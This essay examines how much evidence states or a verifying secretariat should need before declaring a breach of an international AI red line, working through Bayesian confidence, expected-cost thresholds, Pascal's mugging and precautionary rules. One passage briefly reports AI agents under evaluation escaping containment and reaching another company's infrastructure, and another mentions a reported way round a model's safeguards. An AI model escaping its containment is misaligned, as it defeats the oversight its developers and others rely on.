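# How much proof should it take to declare an AI breach when the stakes are high?

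## What a breach finding is and the two ways it can be wrong

An international AI red line is an agreement among states to forbid some behaviour or use of artificial intelligence, with no exceptions beyond those in its text. A breach finding is a formal statement, by a state or an international body, that someone has crossed such a line. The evidence will rarely be conclusive, because much of the relevant activity happens in data centres that outsiders cannot freely inspect, and a party that breaks the rule has good reason to hide it. Whoever makes the finding must therefore decide how sure they need to be. One view is that the standard of proof should be lower for more dangerous activities, because missing a real breach could be catastrophic. An older legal instinct is to require stronger proof for graver charges. Other proposals keep the standard fixed and adjust the response, or set a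 separate standard for each red line.

### What red lines forbid

The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Autonomous cyberattack is a common example. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The Global Call's version would prohibit the uncontrolled release of attack agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. This difference changes what an accuser has to prove. Under the IDAIS wording, a laboratory test could show that a system is able to attack before it has attacked anyone, whereas a ban on release requires proof that somebody released it.

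Help with weapons of mass destruction is another. IDAIS would forbid systems that "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. This is hard to define because, as the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* points out, what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person who asks. An explanation that teaches a trained chemist nothing might help a novice a great deal.

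The remaining example is an undeclared training run above a compute limit. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and compute is the amount of calculation it uses. The rule is fairly clear, since it depends on whether the run exceeded the limit and whether the developer declared it. But an undeclared run harms nobody directly. The danger is what the resulting model might do, which may still be unknown when the developer is accused.

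A breach finding can be in doubt because the facts are unclear or because the definition of a breach is. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this itself, so the basic facts are largely undisputed. Whether the episode would have crossed IDAIS's line depends on whether the harm was "serious", and a clearer definition of that word would help more than further evidence.

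### The reference case

The compute limit is the best running example because Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, has worked out how an agreement on it might operate. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips. Large runs remain legal as long as the state declares them and accepts monitoring. He assumes that the two governments keep competing and that each still values warning of what the other is doing.

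Under his scheme, laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat governed by both states would compare those records with chip inventories and other monitoring. When the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would ask for managed access, meaning an inspection within agreed limits. The secretariat is the verifier (the body that checks compliance), and the state under suspicion is the accused party.

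Daley does not describe a particular accusation, so this example is invented. The secretariat notices that a large data centre has drawn nearly full power for ten weeks, in a pattern that fits a big training run, but nobody has declared a run there. The site's records account for fewer chips than the secretariat believes are there. The operator replies that the chips were serving paying customers, and its government refuses access to one hall, saying it is used for military work.

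Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Daley notes that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A violator could also leave fainter traces by, for example, splitting a run across several firms or countries so that no single site looks suspicious.

### Evidence, confidence, finding and response

Evidence, confidence, finding and response are four separate steps that are easy to confuse. Evidence is what the verifier has, here the power readings, the gap in the chip records and the locked hall. Confidence is the probability that the breach occurred, given that evidence. The finding is a public act, and it needs a threshold, the lowest confidence at which the rules allow it. The response is whatever states then do. Daley suggests graduated consequences such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal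 market access. A response ladder is a series of such measures, running from mild, reversible ones to severe ones that are hard to undo.

These steps do not always occur together. A government might be 90% sure of a breach but make no finding, because publishing its reasons would expose a spy. It might announce a finding it does not believe as a pretext for sanctions it already wanted. It can also respond without a public finding. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 a US government directive required the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, after concern about a reported way round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The episode raised questions about the evidence behind the directive and how anyone could review it.

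The threshold in particular does not come from the instruments. Daley's example is from early 1963, when the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev had proposed three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number depended on how much remaining uncertainty a government would accept, not on a technical result. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

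### From evidence to confidence

How sure the secretariat should be depends on more than the strength of its evidence. It also depends on the prior, the probability of a breach before anyone considers the evidence in question. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a breach than if there was none. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability, joins the two:

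odds of a breach after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance for with the chance against, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hidden run would set off the secretariat's power alarm 45% of the time (the detection probability) and a compliant site would set it off 5% of the time (the false-alarm rate). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 45 divided by 5, or 9. With a prior of 10%, an alarm raises the odds of a breach from 1:9 to 9:9, which puts confidence at 50%. The accused party therefore has a 50% chance of being innocent, not the 5% that the false-alarm rate might suggest.

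If a gap in the records such as the missing chips is three times as likely after a breach as without one, adding it to the evidence changes the odds to 27 to 9 and raises confidence to 75%. Multiplying the odds by three assumes that an alarm doesn't make a gap more likely, either among compliant sites or among sites in breach. That assumption could easily be wrong. A site that took on a rush of commercial work and fell behind with its paperwork would have both an alarm and a gap for the same innocent reason, and 75% would then be too high.

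The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Given the same two signs, an analyst who starts at 1% will end at about 21%, while one who starts at 50% will end at about 96%, and neither will have made an error of reasoning. Washington and Beijing would very likely start from different priors about each other, so they could agree on every sensor reading and still disagree about whether a breach took place.

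The ordinary standard of proof in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A claim meets it if it is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. American courts require clear and convincing evidence in some weightier civil matters, and commentators often put that at around 75%. Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, usually gets a figure of 90% or 95%, sometimes higher. These figures are approximate, and judges mostly decline to attach a percentage to any of the three standards.

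The burden of proof, meaning who has to do the proving, is separate from how much proof is needed. IDAIS would require developers to show convincingly, in advance, that their systems will not cross a red line. This rule leaves open how much proof an accuser needs afterwards.

### Two errors and one threshold

A false finding is a breach finding against a party that complied, and a missed breach is a real breach that nobody declares. A hypothetical caseload shows how the threshold for declaring a breach affects both errors. Suppose the secretariat handles 200 doubtful cases over the life of the treaty and estimates the probability of a breach in each. Its estimates are accurate, so exactly 80% of the cases it rates at 80% are breaches. It rates 40 cases at 95% (38 breaches), 40 at 80% (32 breaches), 40 at 55% (22 breaches) and 80 at 10% (8 breaches). Half of the cases are breaches.

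| Threshold for a finding | Findings | False findings | Missed breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 2 | 62 |
| 75% | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Over 50% | 120 | 28 | 8 |

The rows use the same evidence but different thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 90% to just over 50% catches 54 more breaches but produces 26 more false findings. Because the evidence is fixed, the verifier can't reduce both missed breaches and false findings by changing the threshold.

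The total number of mistakes falls from 64 to 36 as the threshold drops, but this favors the lowest row only if the two errors are equally bad. The error cost ratio is the harm from a missed breach divided by the harm from a false finding. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about how large this ratio is and how much it should change the threshold.

Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which changing the threshold cannot do. Suppose inspectors could settle all 40 of the cases that the secretariat rated at 55%. With the threshold at 75%, missed breaches would fall from 30 to 8 and false findings would stay at 10. A verifier may also be able to report that the evidence is inconclusive, rather than declare a breach or keep silent. Speed matters too, because a correct finding that comes too late may be worth little more than a missed breach. Daley observes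 that a regime supplies information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

Nothing like Daley's treaty existed. The Global Call, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers thought this could happen through either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching talks on a binding treaty.

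With weeks to go, governments were still mostly discussing whether to start. In September, according to Biometric Update, 22 leaders signed a call for independent testing of the most advanced models. The signatories also asked UN members to explore an international institution for standards and verification. The United States and China did not sign. Days later, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. An informal General Assembly plenary on responsible AI was due on 15 December. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked at a summit in Barbados for a multilateral framework by 2027, with independent oversight. Older negotiations were no further along. According to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), states meeting in Geneva in November gave themselves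 until 2028 to work out a possible accord on autonomous weapons and did not commit to binding rules.

Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. The two governments could use the channel to raise their first questions about a suspicious data centre. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

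Then, on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This sounds like a red line, but the American broadcaster VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The report also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An earlier, narrower understanding was better documented. When Xi and President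 Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in a statement and an official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* records.

Nobody could make a sound breach finding under the Shenzhen understanding as it stood, however good the evidence. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance, and they had yet to decide what counts as a major military action. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) address this sort of gap in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, though they add that the methods vary in maturity.

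No binding international agreement appears to set a standard of proof for declaring that an AI red line has been crossed. The most likely candidate is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the Global Call describes as the first binding international treaty on the subject. It requires its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a much broader duty than a ban on one named behaviour. The parties to Daley's imagined treaty would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one, but he also gives no figure for how sure the secretariat must be, and he says that no cryptographic protocol can decide who should judge ambiguous evidence.

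## Why expected-cost reasoning lowers the threshold as stakes rise

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to calculate the figure that Daley leaves open. For each choice, declaring a breach or staying silent, the secretariat would estimate the harm it would do if wrong and multiply that by the chance that it is wrong. The result is the choice's expected cost, and the secretariat takes the choice with the lower one. If missing a breach would be catastrophic, even a modest chance of a breach can give silence the higher expected cost. The secretariat should then declare a breach at a level of confidence that would be far too low for a lesser charge.

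People often reason like this outside court. The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* ask whether "more likely than not" is the right standard when a school considers hiring a possible child molester. Few schools would hire someone they thought had a 10% chance of abusing pupils, even though nine in ten applicants they rejected on that basis would be innocent.

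The notes also contrast criminal with civil cases. A criminal court that acquits for lack of evidence punishes nobody. A civil court has no neutral option, because the injury has already happened and somebody must bear the cost. If the court refuses compensation, the plaintiff bears it. A secretariat with doubts about a data centre is closer to the civil court's position, because other states carry the risk if it says nothing.

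### Deriving the threshold

The secretariat can declare a breach or not, and the breach either occurred or did not. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes.

| | Breach occurred | No breach occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a breach | Correct finding: 0 | False finding: F |
| Do not declare | Missed breach: M | Correct silence: 0 |

F and M are extra costs, each measured against the correct decision in the same circumstances, so the zeros do not mean that correct decisions have no cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden training run does 100 units of harm if nobody responds. A correct finding would let other states cut that harm to 40, and their response would cost them 10. The total cost after a correct finding is 50, so M is 100 minus 50, or 50. An accuser who used 100 for M would set the threshold too low.

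Let p be the secretariat's confidence that the breach occurred. If it declares a breach, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Declaring is cheaper when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

This fraction is the threshold. If missing a breach is much worse than making a false finding, M makes up most of the denominator, so the threshold is low.

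The American legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. In his version, as MIT OpenCourseWare gives it, a juror should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is F/(F + M) with the top and bottom divided by F. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) reached the same rule for computer programs that sort cases into two classes when one kind of error is worse than the other. He stresses that it can be best to act as if one class is true even when the other is more probable.

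The result does not require correct decisions to have a value of zero. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, proves a general version in which each of the four outcomes has its own value. The threshold still depends only on how much better the right decision is than the wrong one when the defendant is guilty, and how much better it is when the defendant is innocent.

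The formula is useful only under two conditions. First, as Elkan points out, a mistake should always cost more than the correct decision. If a false finding does the accuser no harm, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to accuse everyone. This could happen where a government already wants sanctions and needs only a pretext. If a correct finding achieves nothing, perhaps because the developer has already copied the model abroad, the policy with the lowest expected cost is to accuse no one. Second, all costs have to be measured from the same baseline. Elkan shows that even a published dataset on bank loans got this wrong.

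### When higher stakes lower the threshold

In the invented case of the undeclared run, suppose a false finding costs 10 units (F). If the run would produce a fairly ordinary model, a missed breach (M) might also cost 10. The error cost ratio, M/F, is then 1 and the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. If the model might help attackers disable power grids, M might be 90. The ratio rises to 9 and the threshold falls to 10%. If the model might help someone make a pandemic virus, M might be 990, which gives a ratio of 99 and a threshold of 1%.

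Suppose the secretariat is 20% confident that a breach has occurred in the power-grid case. Declaring a breach has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10, or 8 units, while staying silent has an expected cost of 0.2 × 90, or 18 units. Under the rule, the secretariat should declare a breach even though it thinks the accused party is probably innocent.

If the cost of a false finding also rises to 90, the threshold returns to 50%, even though both errors are much worse than in the ordinary case. It stays at 50% if both costs rise to 990. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes the same thing about automated classifiers, where multiplying both error costs by the same number leaves every decision unchanged. Higher stakes therefore justify a lower threshold only if M grows faster than F as the forbidden activity becomes more dangerous.

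Expected-cost reasoning sometimes clearly lowers the threshold as stakes rise. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card purchase. Refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a genuine one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. If the bank approves the purchase, it loses the full amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if the purchase is genuine. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase once the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%. The threshold is just under 4% for a $1,000 purchase and about 2.1% for a $10,000 purchase.

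The threshold never falls below about 1.96%, however large the purchase, because the bank's possible loss grows with the amount, but so does the 2% it gives up by refusing a genuine customer. If both costs eventually grow in proportion to the danger, the threshold levels off instead of approaching zero. A treaty could easily work like this. Other states would probably punish a hidden pandemic-related run more harshly than a late declaration, so a false finding about the run would also do more harm. How large F is for AI is a separate question, but we can't assume it stays fixed.

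Günther applies the same formula to criminal trials and reaches the opposite conclusion, that more serious crimes need more proof. In his account, the base cost of a wrongful acquittal (M) is the same for every crime, while the cost of a wrongful conviction (F) rises with the undeserved punishment. In his example, F is ten times M for murder, which carries a 30-year sentence, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. For shoplifting, which carries at most four years in prison and a fine, the threshold is about 57%.

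He reaches this conclusion by assuming that a judge's decision aims only to give people what they deserve and spare them what they don't, deliberately excluding the benefits of deterring crime and locking up dangerous people. That might be right for a judge, but it seems a poor fit for an AI red line, which states adopt mainly to prevent harm. A secretariat that ignored the consequences of missing a hidden run would neglect the treaty's purpose. Günther's point about punishment still applies, though, because F rises if a graver finding triggers a harsher response.

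Kaplan thought that the necessary probability would vary with the crime and even with the particular defendant. Dale (2022) similarly argues in *On Rational Jurisprudence* that if the costs of wrongful convictions and the benefits of correct ones differ between crimes, a juror who applies one threshold to all of them will not maximize net social benefit. Criminal courts nevertheless use one standard. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the International Criminal Court tries war crimes under the same standard that a local court applies to petty theft.

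### How much evidence a low threshold requires

The evidence needed to meet a 10% threshold depends on the prior probability of a hidden run. If hidden runs are rare, the secretariat may need quite strong evidence to reach even 10%.

A threshold of F/(F + M) is the same as requiring the odds of a breach to exceed F/M. By Bayes' rule, the evidence must therefore satisfy

likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (1 − prior)/prior

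With a prior of 2%, the odds of a breach start at 1 to 49. A 10% threshold means odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence must be at least 49/9, or about 5.4, times as probable after a breach as without one. The table lists this minimum likelihood ratio for the other thresholds, alongside the ratios for the secretariat's power alarm (9) and for the alarm and the missing chips together (27, if they are independent).

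| M/F | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a 2% prior | Alarm alone enough? | Alarm and missing chips enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 441 | No | No |
| 1 | 50% | 49 | No | No |
| 9 | 10% | 5.4 | Yes | Yes |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

The alarm and the missing chips are fairly strong evidence, but they raise confidence in a breach from a prior of 2% to only about 36%. A government that demanded 90% confidence would need evidence more than 16 times as strong.

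If 20 of 1,000 data centres were hiding a run, the alarm would go off at 9 of them (45%) and at 49 of the 980 compliant sites (5%). The chance of a breach after an alarm would then be 9/58, or about 16%. This is above the 10% threshold, so the secretariat would declare a breach in all 58 cases, and about five out of six of these findings would be false. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) discusses a formula for false positives in scientific research that gives the same proportion when applied to these numbers.

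Suppose a false finding has a cost of 1 and a missed breach a cost of 9. Declaring a breach after every alarm produces 49 false findings and misses the 11 breaches that set off no alarm, for a total cost of 49 + 99 = 148. Never declaring a breach misses all 20, for a total cost of 180. On these assumptions, declaring after every alarm is better than never declaring, even though 49 of the 58 findings would be false. Anyone who still objects must think that the ratio of 9 is wrong, or that 49 false findings together do more than 49 times the damage of one.

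Governments might well stop taking the secretariat seriously after the first dozen false findings, and its correct findings would then achieve less. MIT OpenCourseWare lists the effect of repeated decisions on the whole system among the objections to Kaplan's approach. The calculation also treats the number of hidden runs as fixed, although states will change their behaviour once they know the threshold. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* instead looks for the threshold that would best advance social welfare.

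In the 1% row, the secretariat starts at 2%, already above the threshold, so it could declare a breach before looking at any evidence. A clean test would not change this, because the alarm misses more than half of the guilty sites, and a site that sets off no alarm still has about a 1.2% chance of hiding a run. Under this rule, the secretariat would declare a breach at all 1,000 sites, including those that passed the test. Günther argues that a presumption of innocence requires, at the very least, that the prior be below the threshold. A treaty with a 1% threshold would violate this requirement whenever more than one site in a hundred was breaking the rules.

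This also gives accusers an incentive to argue about the prior. Dale proves that setting a threshold barely constrains a juror who may choose any prior beliefs. If the juror would acquit without testimony and convict on some possible testimony, some set of prior beliefs makes all the juror's verdicts fit a probability threshold. His example is a juror who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, regardless of what they say. A government could accept a 50% threshold for breach findings and then hold whatever prior beliefs about its rival would produce the finding it wanted.

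Günther's solution is to set the prior at one minus the threshold. A 90% threshold then means a 10% prior, and the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of at least 81. This sensibly builds in a presumption of innocence when thresholds are high, but a 10% threshold would give a prior of 90%, which is a presumption of guilt. Günther never faces this problem because his thresholds are always above 50%, but a treaty with low thresholds would need another way to set its prior.

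The prior is not much easier to measure. Machete considers it impossible to compute in practical situations, and it is especially hard to compute for hidden training runs because nobody has a reliable count of the ones inspectors missed. The rules could instead set a minimum likelihood ratio and leave the prior out. Kaplow (2024) describes such a test, which goes back to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson in 1933. It accepts a claim when the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value and rejects it otherwise. He notes that such ratios are much more familiar in medicine than in law.

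Washington and Beijing could apply a rule like that without first agreeing on how suspicious to be of each other, but the rule would no longer be tied to expected cost. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a 2% prior to about 17% and a 20% prior to about 71%. If the treaty fixed the ratio at 10, it would therefore require a different level of confidence for each kind of site.

### Costs that nobody can measure

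The costs used so far were made up for convenience. Real costs would include lost trust, damaged industries, the chance of retaliation and whatever harm the model might do, and these have no common unit. Even Günther's comparison of murder with shoplifting needs an exchange rate between prison time and fines. He assumes that three years in prison count as one unit of severity and that one year in prison equals a fine of €500,000. He offers these figures only to show that the method works, and leaves open whether severity should increase linearly with the sentence.

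Disagreement about the ratio can change the decision. If one adviser thinks a missed breach is 3 times as bad as a false finding and another thinks it is 30 times as bad, their thresholds are 25% and about 3%. The secretariat's alarm raises the probability of a breach from 2% to about 16%, which would justify a finding for the second adviser but not the first. The evidence about the data centre could not settle their disagreement about the ratio.

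This is no reason for the secretariat to ignore the formula, because every threshold, even one that lawyers chose by habit, implies a ratio between the harm of a false finding and the harm of a missed breach. A state that insists on 90% is acting as if a false finding were nine times as bad as a missed breach. Dale quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who reports that judges asked to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt generally choose between 75% and 95%. Under the formula, those figures imply that a wrongful conviction is 3 to 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. That may be right for a criminal defendant, but a government that wants the same standard for a hidden run with pandemic potential ought to explain why falsely accusing a state would be so much worse than missing the run.

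Used in this direction, the formula doesn't need precise costs, because it shows a comparison that someone has already made. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites two critics who reject cost-benefit analysis of justice altogether. They would presumably reply that some things should be left out of the comparison. But a verifier has to set a threshold, and it is hard to see how it could defend its choice without referring to the harm on each side.

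A better objection to thresholds below 50% is that a secretariat making a finding at 20% confidence publicly asserts something it thinks is probably false. Günther sees this as a problem for decision-theoretic accounts that allow it, since a judge would be finding someone guilty while believing they are more likely innocent. The examples that make low thresholds attractive avoid this problem, because a bank can refuse a card without calling the customer a thief, and a school can turn down an applicant without accusing anyone.

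A defender of the formula can include this harm in F. Making an accusation you think is probably false, and that turns out to be false, may be worse than being wrong after claiming to be sure, because it damages the accuser's honesty as well as the accused party's interests. Suppose M is 9, and F is 1 for a finding made at 50% confidence or above but 5 for one made below it. The threshold then rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%. The defender keeps the formula but gives up much of the original conclusion. A more natural response is to separate the secretariat's statements from other states' actions, so that the secretariat can report a serious but unproven risk and other states can take precautions without a finding.

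### Enormous costs and tiny probabilities

The formula allows the threshold to fall almost to zero. If someone claims that a missed breach would be a million times as bad as a false finding, the threshold is about one in a million. Human extinction might seem to justify such a ratio. Almost no state could then prove its innocence, because no inspection is reliable enough to bring the estimated probability of a breach down that far.

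Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie, but the mugger raises the promised sum until even a tiny chance of receiving it is worth more, in expectation, than the money in the wallet. If Pascal maximizes expected value, he should hand over the wallet.

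An accuser who wants a breach finding could do the same by describing a worse catastrophe each time the evidence falls short. One answer is that larger promises are less believable, so Pascal's confidence should fall as the fortune grows. This helps only if confidence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, which is hard to guarantee in every case.

The wider debate is about fanaticism, here meaning the view that any certain benefit, however good, is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger one. Most people find this absurd at first. The argument for it starts with a comparison: a 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better than certainly saving 1,000. Reducing the probability by another 1% of its current value and multiplying the number of lives by a thousand again also seems like an improvement. After 1,000 such steps, the chance of success is about 1 in 23,000, and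 the number of lives is more than the universe could contain. If every step was an improvement, and if "better than" carries through the chain, the final gamble is better than certainly saving 1,000 people.

To avoid that conclusion, someone has to reject one of the steps or deny that the last option must be better than the first when each is better than the one before it. Rejecting a step means believing that, beyond some point, no increase in the number of lives makes up for a slightly lower chance of saving them. Both positions have defenders, but philosophers have not settled the matter because each has a consequence that is hard to accept.

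The usual practical fixes have problems too. One is to cap how much any outcome can count. If M can never exceed 99 times F, the threshold never falls below 1%, but two disasters at the cap then count equally, even if one kills a thousand times as many people. Another fix is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 data centres each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of hiding a catastrophic run, each falls below the cut-off. A verifier that examined them one at a time would ignore them all, even though the chance that at least one is hiding such a run is nearly 5%.

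The risk of extinction may not justify a near-zero threshold, because false findings can also have a tiny chance of leading to catastrophe, especially when the accused party has nuclear weapons. Suppose that missing a breach adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, and that a false finding adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an equally bad war. These probabilities are invented, and the comparison leaves out all smaller harms. M is then ten times F, and the threshold is about 9%. Making both outcomes a thousand times worse would not change the threshold, because their size cancels out.

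The threshold now depends on the two small probabilities. If the chance of war is 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 50%. If it is 1 in a million, the threshold is about 1%. Nobody can estimate such chances well enough to choose between these thresholds with much confidence. An accuser who mentions the catastrophe on only one side leaves out half of the calculation.

The argument for moderate reductions still holds. A 10% risk is too large to count as Pascalian, and a bank can reasonably refuse a $1,000 purchase at a 4% risk of fraud. Pascal's mugging is a reason to distrust thresholds that depend on the most frightening scenario anyone can describe, but it is a much weaker reason for a verifier to demand the same confidence for a serious hidden run as for a paperwork violation.

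### Having more than two options

The derivation assumed that the secretariat must either declare a breach or stay silent. Courts often face such a choice. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, a court usually cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability that they did it, even where decision theory would favour that. A verifier, by contrast, can also inspect, wait or report that the evidence is inconclusive.

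Cooper and colleagues give a reason to want the last of these when a statistical model supplies the probability. They trained 100 models on different samples of the same data about former prisoners and used each to predict whether particular people would reoffend. All the models gave the same prediction for one person, but their predictions for another were split about evenly. In a larger test on the same data, the predictions were effectively arbitrary for nearly a quarter of people. They propose a method that leaves such cases unclassified. If the secretariat used a model of this kind on power readings, a site's reported confidence might cross the threshold only because the model was trained on one sample of past cases rather than another.

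An inspection can change the threshold even when the probability is sound. In the earlier example, with F = 1 and M = 9, a choice between declaring and silence gives a threshold of 10%. If the secretariat can also order an inspection that costs 0.5 and always finds the truth, declaring immediately is best only when (1 − p) × 1 is less than 0.5, which means confidence above 50%. Silence is best only when 9p is less than 0.5, which means confidence below about 6%. Between these figures, the secretariat should inspect. The threshold for an immediate finding has risen from 10% to 50%, although the stakes are unchanged, because an accusation is no longer the secretariat's only precaution.

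This depends on how much harm the delay does. Suppose that, when there really is a breach, waiting for inspectors does another 4 units of harm because the developer uses the time to finish and copy the model. The expected cost of inspecting is now 0.5 + 4p. At a confidence of 10%, all three choices have an expected cost of 0.9, and at any other level either silence or an immediate finding has a lower expected cost than inspecting. The threshold therefore returns to 10%. The same happens if the accused government refuses to let the inspectors in, though the refusal may itself be evidence that changes p. The case for declaring a breach on weak evidence is therefore strongest when the danger is grave and close and nobody can check in time.

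## Precautionary arguments for acting on weak evidence

The threshold formula requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate one for hidden training runs. Precautionary reasoning is meant for such cases. Its defenders hold that a serious threat can justify action before anyone knows how likely it is, so they would let the secretariat take action on the data centre without first settling whether its confidence is 5% or 20%.

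The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy. Steel writes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that it has spread through international agreements since the 1980s, on subjects from chlorofluorocarbons to climate change, but remains notoriously difficult to define.

### What the principle tells states to do

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. If an AI treaty copied this wording, a government could not refuse an inspection just because nobody had yet proved that a hidden training run took place. But the treaty's secretariat still wouldn't know how much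 evidence a finding of breach requires. A state that insisted on 90% confidence would comply with the principle, because 90% is less than full certainty.

The Wingspread Statement, which Steel also quotes, is stronger. It requires precautionary measures when there is a threat of harm to health or the environment, even if some of the causes and effects have not been fully established scientifically. It does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective.

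Both texts best fit activities that everyone agrees are happening, such as a factory releasing a chemical that may or may not be harmful. At the data centre, it is unclear whether the operator did anything forbidden at all. Precaution therefore supports the compute limit more directly than it supports a breach finding. States that ban undeclared runs because they can't tell what the resulting models will do have already taken a precaution against an uncertain harm. Accusing a particular state of breaking the ban requires a further claim about what that state did.

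### Choosing by the worst case

Some philosophers make precaution more exact with the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden run does 100 units of harm if nobody responds. The secretariat has found the evidence late, so a correct finding would only reduce the total harm to 95 units. A false finding would do 10 units of harm.

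| | Breach occurred | No breach occurred | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a breach | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| Do not declare | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin favours declaring a breach, because the worst-case loss is 95 from declaring and 100 from not declaring. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so it gives this result however unlikely the breach is. If the losses were the same at every site, a secretariat following the rule would have to accuse every data centre in the world, including those that had set off no alarm.

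Steel points out that other writers connect precaution with a different rule, minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available result. This rule favours silence, because declaring a breach falls short by 10 if the site complied, while silence falls short by only 5 if the site did not comply. A treaty that required the secretariat to "take a precautionary approach" would not specify which rule to use.

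In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting when maximin applies, to avoid its worst results. Steel sets out four conditions from this proposal, and the case of the suspicious data centre fits them poorly.

| Gardiner's condition | The suspicious data centre |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows anything about the probabilities | Partly met: the secretariat may know its alarm's error rates but has no reliable prior |
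| The precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe | Not met: a finding does not switch off a computer, and the developer may have copied the model |
| The precaution costs very little | Not met by a public accusation, though perhaps by a request for records |
| Every alternative might end in catastrophe | Met only if inspection and other milder steps would fail or come too late |

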